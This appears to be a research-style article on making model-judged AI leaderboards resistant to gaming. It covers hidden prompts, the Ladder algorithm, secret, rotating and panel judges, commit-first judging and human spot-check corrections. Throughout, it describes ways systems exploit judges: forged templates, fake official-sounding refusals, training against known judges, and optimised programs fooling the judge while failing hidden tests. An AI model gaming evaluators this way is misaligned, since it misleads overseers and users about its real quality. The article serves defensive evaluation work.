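An entrant on a model-judged leaderboard could in principle do this without seeing the prompts. The entrant would build a system that writes in two styles and picks one for each prompt by an arbitrary rule, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters. They would submit many versions with different rules, then combine the rules that scored well. The gain would be smaller, because the judge would often reach the same verdict on either style.

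Blum and Hardt's defense, the Ladder algorithm, limits what each submission reveals. Their version uses error rates, but in terms of win rates it works like this:

1. The operator chooses a step size, for example 2 points.
2. A developer submits a system, and the operator scores it on the hidden prompts without reporting the result yet.
3. If the score beats the developer's best published score by more than the step, the operator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it as the new best.
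4. Otherwise, the operator publishes the old best again.

Suppose the step is 2 points, a developer's published score is 50, and the next three submissions score 51.3, 49.0 and 52.6. The developer sees 50, 50 and 52. The random submissions in the attack would nearly always return the old score, so the attacker would learn very little. The published score can also rise at most about 50 times, however often the developer submits.

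This allowed Blum and Hardt to prove a guarantee that holds for any strategy the developer might use. With high probability, the published score differs from the true score of the developer's best submission by at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions, n is the number of prompts, and scores run from 0 to 1. For 1,000 submissions and 805 prompts, ignoring the constant, this is

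(log(805,000) / 805)^(1/3) ≈ (13.6 / 805)^(1/3) ≈ 0.26

or 26 points of win rate. A guarantee that loose is useless for ranking systems a few points apart. Bringing the figure down to 5 points would take about 150,000 prompts. A cleverer algorithm could improve on this only so far, because Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), which is about 0.09 here, again ignoring constants.

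The Ladder does better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its step size automatically from the standard error of the difference between a new submission and the developer's previous best. If two versions of a system received different verdicts on a fifth of AlpacaEval's prompts, the step would be about 1.6 points. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, an ordinary leaderboard reported a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score was only slightly too high. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants.

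A developer with several accounts could get around the simplest form of the Ladder, because it keeps a separate record for each team. This is a realistic worry, since 78 of the 149 teams in the AssetOpsBench competition listed more than one username. Many of those teams presumably just had several members, though. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter form that compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard instead of with the team's own record.

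### Prompts that leave the operator's computers

Hidden prompts can also leak more directly. Most leading commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so the operator has to send the test prompts to the developer, who can log them. Of the 33 models on the NitiBench+ leaderboard, 13 are available only this way.

ARC Prize deals with this by keeping two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the "semi-private" set has gone to commercial models and so carries some risk of leakage, while the set that decides the final competition scores has stayed fully private. The companies have agreed not to retain the data, and ARC Prize releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. The agreements help, but an outsider can't easily verify that a company has deleted its logs.

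Model-judged leaderboards also leak prompts through the judge, which has to read them. NitiBench+ uses judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all three companies also have models on the leaderboard. Even when the operators run an open-weight entrant on their own hardware, they send the hidden question and the entrant's answer to all three companies for grading. They presumably send the court's verdict too, since the rubric includes whether the answer matches it. An operator could avoid this by running an open-weight model locally as the judge, but might have to accept a weaker judge.

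### Replacing the prompts

If hidden prompts leak, the operator can replace them and then publish the old ones so that outsiders can check past scores. But it is hard to keep supplying new prompts. The NitiBench+ reserve is large enough for only one full replacement of the hidden part. After that, the operators would have to prepare more cases, which human annotators have to check against the original rulings.

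Selecting prompts automatically takes less work. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, advertised "frequent updates" when it launched Arena-Hard in April 2024. Li and colleagues designed their software to pick new prompts from user conversations without human help. The second version came about a year later and appears in the file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*. The new version's prompts were public from the start, so developers could tune for them immediately.

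The second version also changed the judge and the reference model. If a system scored 50 on the old version and 40 on the new one, the drop could come from harder prompts, a stricter judge or better reference answers. An operator can separate these effects by running about ten old entrants through intermediate versions, for example with the new prompts but the old judge and reference model. At the $25 per entrant that LMSYS quoted at the launch, each intermediate version would cost about $250.

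Even if the judge and reference stay the same, a 2-point rise in win rate on new test prompts isn't reliable evidence of progress, because chance alone can move the win rate by that much on lists of 805 prompts.

### One sealed examination

Cruz and Aji propose an annual event modeled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organizers would publish the rules in advance, including limits on answer length and computing time, but would keep the problems and even their types secret. They would also publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted problem set so that anyone could later confirm it hadn't changed.

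Developers would then submit a final version of their system before the organizers ran every entrant on the problems in the same software. Afterwards, the organizers would release the problems and the scoring code. Problem setters could not enter systems in the same round.

If developers receive a score only after they can no longer change their entry, they can't use the scores to tune it to the hidden prompts. They can still compare many variants on their own tests beforehand, but they can't pick the one that happened to do well on the leaderboard's test by luck. Publishing the prompts afterward also lets outsiders check everything, which permanently hidden prompts don't allow.

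The procedure has considerable drawbacks. A model released the week after the event would have no score until the next one. Results from different years would be hard to compare, because the problems and even the types of problem would change. With only a few tasks, the ranking could depend heavily on which ones the committee chose. Commercial models would still run on their developers' servers, where the organizers can't confirm that the system has stayed the same, so Cruz and Aji would report those results separately as less certain. They acknowledge that nobody has tried the full procedure.

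Hiding part of the prompt set and keeping replacements in reserve is more practical than a sealed examination for a leaderboard that has to score new models every month. A sealed examination suits rarer and more consequential claims, such as a company's claim to have the best model of the year.

### Exploits that work on any prompt

Hiding the test prompts doesn't stop an entrant from exploiting the judge's preferences. The null model's cheat didn't depend on the test prompts, and the fake refusals that Liu and colleagues found earned high scores on prompts the model had never seen.

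The Ladder doesn't help here, because its guarantee covers only the score the same judge would give on an unlimited supply of prompts. A developer also doesn't need to submit anything to find an exploit. The three judges on NitiBench+ are commercial models that anyone can pay to use, and their instructions are public, along with 498 cases to practice on. A developer could train a system against these judges for months without the operators knowing. If the system learned a style of legal argument that earned an extra point on every answer, its public and hidden scores would both rise by a point, and the gap between them would stay close to zero.

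## Hiding, rotating and combining judges

An exploit that works on any prompt loses its value only if the judge changes or the developer can't find out what the judge rewards. An operator can hide the judge model or its instructions, combine the verdicts of several judges, or rotate among them.

| Design | What an entrant can still learn | What outsiders can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Secret judge model | Its general tastes, from scores and from similar public models | Any verdict, until the operator reveals the judge |
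| Known model with secret instructions | Most of what the model itself rewards | Whether the instructions favor anyone |
| Known panel, verdicts combined | Everything | Nothing, but a rerun costs several times as much |
| Known judges taking turns | Everything except which judge gets which prompt | Whether the assignment was fair, unless the operator publishes it |

### A secret judge

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a private judge. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, and the judge labels each answer as violating the rules or not. The official test uses 12,000 secret prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the judge as an ensemble of open safety models that were combined and fine-tuned. MLCommons keeps the rule for combining the models'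 verdicts confidential so that nobody can use it to get a perfect score.

Developers can still query this private judge before the official test, through an online practice test that uses about half as many prompts as the full set. They are not allowed to publish the results under the MLCommons name, but they can use them internally. The practice test helps honest developers find unsafe answers before a release. It also lets a developer score one version after another with the judge that will decide the grade. No one seems to have published a measurement of how far entrants have tuned their systems towards this judge.

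A stricter operator could refuse practice runs, but developers could still use scores to identify the judge, or guess which model it is. A developer who has official scores for several versions of a system can run a few public models as judges on similar prompts and see which ranks the versions in the same order. Guessing can work because few companies make models strong enough to judge frontier systems, so a developer who trains against all of those models has probably included the secret judge or a close relative. A private fine-tuned model is harder to guess, though it may keep many of the errors of the open model it came from.

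Secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning a verdict, noticing that the judge and the top entrant come from the same company, or finding an exploit before a cheater does. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns of financial incentives and conflicts of interest at private evaluators, and of biases even when they act in good faith. An operator can reduce the problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the judge's files at the start and releasing the judge after retiring it. Outsiders could then check the old scores, but too late to correct any decision based on them.

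### Secret instructions

Hiding only the instructions is easier, because the operator can keep using a commercial model. But it gives little protection against a determined cheater, since the null model's forgery still worked when the researchers had seen only paraphrases of the template.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured how much such secrets help a developer who doesn't forge anything. Their system wrote reports with citations on topics such as the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. For each topic, human assessors had listed 10 to 20 questions with answers that a good report should cover. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, checked which of these answers each sentence contained and whether the cited document supported the sentence.

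When Dietz and colleagues gave their system the judge's instructions, so that it could discard any sentence the judge would reject, the share of citations that the judge accepted rose by 18% to 20%. Giving the system the assessors' list of facts instead raised the share of facts covered by 44% to 59%. With both, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on every measure. The list of facts therefore helped more than the instructions, but the system used the same Llama model as the judge, so the experiment shows only what the instructions add for a developer who already knows the model.

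Some of the improvement may have been real. Dietz and colleagues compared two reports on one topic themselves and disagreed about which had more relevant facts, but one of them found the tuned report's citations more faithful. In a 2025 evaluation, however, filtering with the judge's instructions raised the citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all their variants ended up between 0.97 and 0.99. In a related task where people checked the citations, their variants ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the judge's scores apparently no longer separated systems that people could still tell apart.

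Honest developers also use judging instructions to learn what the operator considers a good answer. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria and hide only the exact template, which would at least make the template harder to forge.

### When an exploit fools one judge out of three

Suppose a developer has found an exploit that makes its model win every comparison under judge A. Judges B and C don't reward the exploit, and each prefers the model's answer half the time. An accurate win rate would be 50%.

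If the operator averages the three win rates, the entrant gets

(100% + 50% + 50%) / 3 ≈ 66.7%

Under a majority vote, judge A always votes for the entrant, so the entrant loses only when B and C both vote against it. If B and C judge independently, that happens a quarter of the time and the win rate is 75%. If they always agree, it happens half the time and the win rate is 50%. With a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, the result is

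majority win rate = 75% − 25% × ρ

A majority vote therefore resists this exploit better than the mean only if ρ is above one third. Correlation between judges usually weakens a panel, but here it helps because B and C don't share A's error and can outvote A together.

The operator could also send each prompt to one of the three judges at random. The expected win rate is then

(1/3 × 100%) + (2/3 × 50%) ≈ 66.7%

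which is the same as the mean. For a developer who knows the pool, random rotation acts like one fixed judge that gives the average verdict. The developer can train against it by picking a judge at random for each training example. Not knowing which judge will score which prompt makes the final score a little noisier but doesn't make the exploit less profitable on average.

Averaging and rotation both cut the gain from this exploit from 50 points to about 17, but they also make an exploit that works on all three judges the best one to look for. A developer's incentive changes only if the operator uses a judge that was unavailable during development and whose errors differ from those of the known judges. In the example, the entrant would score 50% with a hidden judge that doesn't share A's weakness and 100% with one that does.

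A panel also helps detect exploits. Separate win rates of 100%, 50% and 50% from three judges are a much clearer warning than their average of 66.7%. Honest entrants will also show some spread because judges have different preferences, so the operator should look for entrants whose spread is unusually large for the leaderboard.

### Judges that take turns

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, studied how much the choice of judges affects a score. If an entrant writes m answers to each of n prompts, and K judges from a pool of P score all of them, the variance of its average score is

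σ²(prompts) / n + σ²(answers) / nm + σ²(rest) / nmK + [σ²(judges) / K] × (P − K) / (P − 1)

The first three terms are noise and shrink as the operator adds prompts. The last measures how much stricter or more lenient the chosen judges are than the whole pool, and more prompts don't reduce it. With a single judge, it equals the full variance between judges. For Gemini 3 Flash on MT-Bench's 80 questions, with one answer per question, the last term was 0.435 and the other three added up to 0.013. Choosing one judge at random would therefore shift the score, with a standard deviation of about 0.66 points on a ten-point scale.

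The judge term disappears when every judge scores everything, but that multiplies the number of judge calls. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues instead shuffle the prompts and assign them to the judges in a fixed cycle. Each judge scores an equal share, so the effects of strict and lenient judges cancel out, and the number of calls is the same as with one judge.

They tried this with five models that were both the entrants and the judges. On MT-Bench, three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B came last in the panel's average but tied for first when it was the judge. They then tried different ways of using five judge calls per question and counted how often the top model differed from the full panel's.

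| Use of the five judge calls | Top model differed |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Judges in a cycle | 20% |

On MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, using a single judge changed the top-ranked model 20% of the time, while none of the methods with several judges changed it.

This is a good reason to use a cycle, but Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues tested it only against judge bias, not against entrants that optimize for the judges. They also took the five-judge average as the correct result, so an error that all five share stays in the score. With the exploit that fools one judge in three, a cycle removes the random variation in which judges are drawn, but the entrant still scores about 66.7%.

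Averaging the scores of several judges also preserves some of each judge's preference for its own answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a test of whether answers stick to a given document, reports that models scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average. If three companies each supply one judge, their own models keep about a third of that advantage, and a fourth company's model gets none. An operator could leave out the judge made by the entrant's developer, but then different entrants would be scored by different panels.

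A temporarily missing judge can bias a panel's results. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares products that answer questions from a collection of documents. Its judges, which came from different developers, agreed on 98.9% of gradings. But when one judge was missing, the tie-breaking rule systematically disadvantaged one company's answers. Adding the missing verdicts reversed all 12 of those decisions. An operator should therefore wait for a missing verdict instead of breaking the tie.

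GDPval-AA already rotates its judges, but there seems to be no published test of whether this has made the leaderboard harder to tune for.

### Judges from different developers share mistakes

Many operators choose judges from different companies in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this hope with nine models from seven companies. Most of the tasks were short reading problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which 100 people had already labeled. Kohli treated the most common human label as correct and measured how often the judges were wrong on the same items. With k judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel contains about as much information as this number of independent judges:

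effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

On the first set of problems, ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Task | Effective votes out of nine | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
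| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because an operator needs human labels to know which judge is best. On the first task, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so a majority vote was clearly better than picking one at random.

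Using judges from different companies helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each company was worth 1.9 independent votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

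Many of the reading problems are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority opinions. But the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, where the chatbot answers have definite labels. Kohli's judges are no longer the newest models, and none of the tasks involved long answers.

An operator with some human labels can use them to choose panel members, which works better than choosing by company. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, test whether each candidate judge improves predictions when added to the others' verdicts. They drop judges that add nothing and call some judges only for certain types of prompt. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes deliberately misleading ones, this reached 73.3% accuracy with about 3.5 judge calls per item, compared with 66.9% when using all seven judges every time. On votes from Chatbot Arena,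 the method stopped after one judge because further judges didn't help enough.

One good judge can therefore be a sensible choice. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims. Its operators used only OpenAI's o3-mini-high to save money, although three judges were sometimes more accurate. On one part of the data, o3-mini-high was more accurate than the majority vote.

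### Training against a panel

Kohli's correlations come from ordinary answers. A developer who optimizes against a panel looks for the unusual answers that all its members get wrong.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested a panel of judges by rewarding a model according to the lowest of three judges' scores, so an answer had to satisfy all three. The judges did not have the correct answers. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while the model's true accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, which was not used in training, accepted even more of the wrong answers, and its rate rose from 56% to 85%. An operator who had kept that fourth judge secret and used it to check the results would therefore have seen the same false improvement.

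Other exploits transfer less easily from one judge to another. The optimized null model worked on GPT-4 Turbo but not on GPT-3.5, while the fake refusals that Liu and colleagues found also worked on a judge that was not used in training. This is probably because the null model relied on a string of tokens fitted to one judge, while the refusals were ordinary prose that made a false claim sound official. Hiding the judge therefore probably protects well against exploits fitted to a particular judge, but much less well against persuasive writing.

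For factual claims, an operator can check answers against evidence instead of adding another judge. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates how likely the members of a panel are to miss the same false claims. If the risk is high, it checks the answers they accepted against evidence. This isn't possible for every prompt, but it gives the operator information that doesn't come from the judges.

These experiments cover a fixed panel and a judge left out of training. No published experiment seems to have trained an entrant against rotating judges, or against a leaderboard that regularly brings in new judges.

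### Making the judge answer first

In commit-first judging, the judge solves the task and records its own answer before comparing it with the entrant's. It accepts the entrant's answer only if the two match. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that this cut the acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2% in a sample of 128. The method worked even when the judge could see the entrant's answer, because the judge had to compare that answer with its own instead of deciding how convincing it looked.

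Telling a judge to reason step by step while it reads the entrant's answer doesn't have the same effect. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), this instruction left the acceptance rate at 71.9%. Gozel also examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation tools. Commit-first judging would make sense for 24 of these judges, but none of the 24 used it. Nine used the step-by-step version, and all nine had copied the same template, including a typo.

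Gozel then tested the method on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in batches of eight, and a search kept the two highest-scoring programs to start the next batch. Half the score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. Most of the programs also merged ranges with a gap between them, so that 1–2 and 3–4 became 1–4. In two runs with an ordinary judge, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line in the winning program as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

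On another task, reading durations written as text, commit-first judging raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly written durations and passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the programs ended up passing the same share of tests as the judge's solution, while their average score was 0.99. In the other run, they ended at 95.8%, so entrants don't always copy the judge's mistake, even though a judge that compares everything with its own wrong answer rewards them for doing so.

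An operator can estimate this risk with little effort by asking the judge to solve the tasks and marking its solutions with a reliable test. The more capable model isn't always the better judge for a particular task. In three attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 solved the ranges task once and never solved the durations task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the ranges task all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it when it was the ordinary judge.

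Gozel says these attempts predicted where commit-first judging would work, but one success in three is a weak case for using it. The judge committed to one solution per run. At that success rate, it would get the ranges task right in both runs only about one time in nine, so the clean results there may be partly luck.

Commit-first judging suits prompts with a definite answer, such as calculations or factual questions. It is of little use for a leaderboard of travel posts or advice, because two good answers can be completely different. Arena-Hard-Auto's judge also writes its own answer first, but it already has both entrants' answers in its input and gives an overall preference, so it lacks the strict match that makes commit-first judging work.

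### Changing the judge without breaking the record

An operator eventually has to replace the judge, because its developer retires the model or entrants have learned to exploit it. Brueckner and colleagues treat the level of K-Bench's scores as a property of the judges. A new judge will therefore usually move every score, and a 45 from the old judge won't mean the same as a 45 from the new one.

The most important precaution is to store every entrant's answers from the start, along with the prompts, reference answers and individual verdicts. Some models will no longer be available when the judge changes, and they can be rescored only from their stored answers. Rescoring is often affordable. At AlpacaEval's price of under $10 per entrant, rescoring 200 entrants would cost less than $2,000.

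FACTS Grounding, a live leaderboard, changed its judges in its second version. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the operators replaced the original three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judges' instructions, but kept the same prompts. They chose the new judges by comparing candidates with human ratings of 320 answers. They tested most candidates with both the old and the new instructions to separate the effect of a new model from that of new wording.

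If rescoring everything is too expensive, the operator can rescore about ten anchor models that cover the whole range of the leaderboard. Suppose that three of them scored 30, 50 and 70 with the old judge and score 25, 44 and 63 with the new one. They fit the line

new score = 0.95 × old score − 3.5

An entrant that scored 60 with the old judge should now score about 53.5. If it scores 40, it may have overfitted to the old judge, or the new judge may score its style lower. Human readers can help decide which. The anchors should be models that nobody tuned for the old judge, such as those released before the leaderboard opened. Otherwise, the line will include the effect of overfitting and make the entrant's drop look normal.

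An operator that stores answers can also use a newly released model as a hidden judge with little extra work. Developers outside the company that released the model could not have queried it while building the entrants already on the leaderboard. The operator can rescore the old answers with the new model and look for unusual drops, even without making it the official judge. This works only for errors that the new model doesn't share with the old judge.

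When changing judges, the operator should publish both sets of scores side by side for a few months, then freeze the old series instead of joining the two into one line. It's sensible to announce the date in advance but not the new judge, so developers don't have time to tune for it.

The judge can also change by accident if a software update alters its instructions. While Gozel was preparing the study, a routine update of DeepEval, one of the eight tools, changed three judging prompts. It corrected one prompt's description of its scale and removed the words "otherwise I WILL DIE" from the other two. An operator who relies on such a tool therefore has to keep the software version fixed as well as the model.

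## Checking the judge against human raters and other outcomes

A judge that never changes can still be wrong about an entrant, and adding more model judges doesn't correct the mistakes they share. An operator can find these mistakes with a human spot check, in which people rate a sample of the answers the judge has scored. The operator can also use these ratings to correct the score.

### Correcting a score with 100 human ratings

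Suppose a leaderboard has 900 prompts. The operator picks 100 at random, and people decide whether the entrant's answer to each one beats the reference answer. The judge decides all 900. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the operator calculates

corrected score = judge's average on the other 800 prompts + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the 100

If the judge was 10 points too generous on the sample, the correction takes 10 points off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), though survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages. It is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the sample is random. With N prompts that only the judge scores and n that people score too, its variance is

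Var(judge's verdict) / N + Var(human verdict − judge's verdict) / n

and the standard error is the square root of that.

Take an honest entrant that the judge gives a win rate of 80% and people give 78%. People and the judge disagree on 10 of the 100 prompts, with the judge too generous on six and too strict on four. The variance of the difference is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error is

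√(0.16 / 800 + 0.0996 / 100) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

Another entrant also gets 80% from the judge, but it has an exploit and people give it only 62%. The judge is now too generous on 22 of the 100 prompts and too strict on four:

√(0.16 / 800 + 0.2276 / 100) ≈ 0.050, or 5.0 points.

| | Honest entrant | Entrant with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected win rate | 78% | 62% |
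| Standard error of the corrected win rate | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error from the 100 human ratings alone | 4.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Human ratings that would be equally precise without the judge | 143 | 95 |
| The same, with the best weight on the judge | 177 | 120 |

The judge's verdicts improve the estimate for the honest entrant as much as 43 more human ratings would, but they make the estimate for the entrant with the exploit slightly worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge's average also included its verdicts on the 100, the standard errors would fall to 3.3 and 4.8, which only just removes the loss for the entrant with the exploit. The judge therefore saves the least human work on the entrants that most need checking.

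The spot check's 100 ratings are still plenty to detect an exploit of this size, because the 18-point gap between people and the judge is nearly four times its standard error. But 100 ratings are too few to establish precisely what score the entrant deserves.

The last row of the table comes from a refinement in *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023). The operator starts from the human average and adds only a fraction λ of what the judge contributes:

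corrected score = human average on the 100 + λ × (judge's average on the 800 − judge's average on the 100)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, and is about 0.64 for the honest entrant and 0.47 for the other. With the best λ, adding the judge can't make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone. In practice, the operator has to estimate the best λ from the same few ratings, so the savings will be a little smaller than in the table.

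In practice, adding a poor judge's verdicts to human ratings can be worse than using the ratings alone. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), adding the raw verdicts of a small Qwen model was equivalent to collecting 2% more human ratings on one task, but to discarding 40% of the human ratings on a related task.

### Why a judge rarely does better than doubling the ratings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. If ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts on an entrant's answers, no unbiased method of this kind can make the human ratings worth more than

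1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their actual number, however many verdicts the judge supplies. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the entrant succeeds. In that situation, the judge can at best double the value of the human ratings.

Suppose a strong entrant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the answers correctly. If the judge accepts five of the ten wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, half of the answers it rejects are correct. Its verdicts contain so little information about the entrant's failures that combining them with 100 human ratings gives an estimate at most as precise as 125 human ratings would give alone.

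The limit assumes that people rate a random sample and that each verdict is a win or a loss, though Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result for judges that return probabilities. The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than writing one. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the entrant, the maximum factor rises from two to four. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

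If an entrant wins half its comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. GPT-4's 69% agreement with AlpacaEval's raters would then make 100 human ratings worth at most about 117. Agreement of 80%, as on MT-Bench, would make them worth at most 156, and doubling their value would require agreement above 85%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same relationship more positively, noting that even a judge with modest agreement reduces the number of human reviews needed.

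High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of each entrant's answers can still score one entrant 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, so it could reverse any gap smaller than 30 points. They also describe a case where the judge reverses the whole ranking. This happens when the questions are yes-or-no, the judge uses its own answers as the key, and every entrant is right wherever the judge is right. Entrants then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, and because the judge marks correct answers to those questions as mistakes, better entrants score lower.

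#### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

The limit covers only unbiased methods, so a method that accepts a little bias could do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates an entrant's failure rate together with how often the judge catches a bad answer and how often it wrongly flags a good one. The method restricts the judge's two rates to certain bounds, then finds the three values that together make all the human and judge verdicts most probable. The bounds prevent a small, unlucky sample of human ratings from producing implausible estimates of the judge's rates.

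This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods, equivalent to collecting roughly 10% more ratings. Splitting the answers into groups by the judge's confidence, and estimating each group separately, reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains came from small or old models and were largest when there were few human labels. Shen and colleagues also calculate the bounds from the same human ratings that they use for the estimate. Their theory doesn't cover this reuse, which weakens the guarantee.

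If an operator reuses bounds from earlier entrants to collect fewer ratings, those bounds can be wrong for a new entrant. In the example above, the judge caught 16 of the honest entrant's 22 losing answers, which Shen and colleagues' procedure would turn into a range of roughly 60% to 81%. The judge caught only 16 of the 38 losing answers from the entrant with the exploit, or 42%, which is outside that range.

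### Why each entrant needs its own correction

The simplest shortcut, measuring the judge's average error once and subtracting it from every score, leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose a leaderboard has 49 honest entrants that the judge overrates by 2 points and one cheat that it overrates by 18. The average error is 2.3 points, so the honest entrants lose about the right amount, but the cheat's 80% becomes 77.7% when it should be 62%.

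Correcting every model's score with the same judge error rates can give the wrong ranking, even without cheating. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49, so an operator who trusted the interval would have confidently chosen the wrong model.

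The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and the shared correction magnified this difference. Using separate human labels for each model and the weighted method put Gemma ahead again, but its 14.9-point lead was too large. Fiedler concludes that all the estimates deserve caution when a judge is this poor. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied, the shared correction also gave false confidence that one model was better.

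### Choosing the answers that people rate

The operator should check every entrant if the cost allows. AlpacaEval reported in 2023 that 100 crowd-worker comparisons cost $30, so checking 200 entrants with 100 comparisons each would cost $6,000 at that price. Checking only the top ten would be cheaper, but it would miss models far down the table that a company can still advertise as the best small or open model. The operator also needs results from ordinary entrants to know how large a gap between human raters and the judge is normal.

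When the raters have to be lawyers or doctors, checking every entrant may be impossible. A reasonable plan is then to check all entrants that are near the top or have risen unusually fast, and a random sample of the rest.

For each entrant, the random sample of answers should come first because it makes the correction unbiased. The operator should draw it after the developer submits the answers, so that nobody can prepare specially for the sampled prompts. Rating more prompts is usually better than having several people rate the same ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a proof that this holds for comparisons between two answers, under certain assumptions, once the budget is large enough. With 300 ratings available, an operator would therefore normally get one rating on each of 300 prompts instead of three on each of 100.

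Targeted samples find some problems faster. The operator can choose answers on which a panel's judges disagree, or prompts where the entrant improved most over its earlier version. Choosing only answers that the judge was unsure about can miss good exploits, because they make the judge confident. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a compromise that draws 10% of the sample uniformly at random and picks the rest in proportion to the predicted chance of a machine error.

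Before adding ratings from a targeted sample to the corrected score, the operator has to weight them to account for each prompt's chance of selection. If one prompt had a 20% chance and another had 5%, the second gets four times the weight. *Metric Match* (2026) explains that well-chosen probabilities can make the estimate more precise for the same number of labels. But *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) notes that changing the plan after seeing the early ratings can bias the result when the operator pools them all. That paper's benchmark is a simpler method that divides the answers into groups by the judge's score, draws randomly within each group, and averages the human ratings, with no need for a correction formula. For most leaderboards, it is probably easiest to keep a random sample for the score and a separate targeted sample for finding exploits.

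An entrant's stored answers don't change, so checking the judge's scores against human ratings once per entrant is enough until the operator changes the judge or the entrant submits new answers. The operator can also use those ratings to compare how much an entrant improved according to the judge with how much it improved according to people.

### Deciding when a gap is large enough to act on

Most judges are somewhat too generous or too strict with everyone, so the operator should compare the gap between an entrant's judge and human scores with the usual gap across entrants. With 100 ratings, an honest entrant's measured gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Among 50 honest entrants, about one will have a gap more than two standard errors worse than usual by chance. Three standard errors, or roughly 10 points, is a safer threshold.

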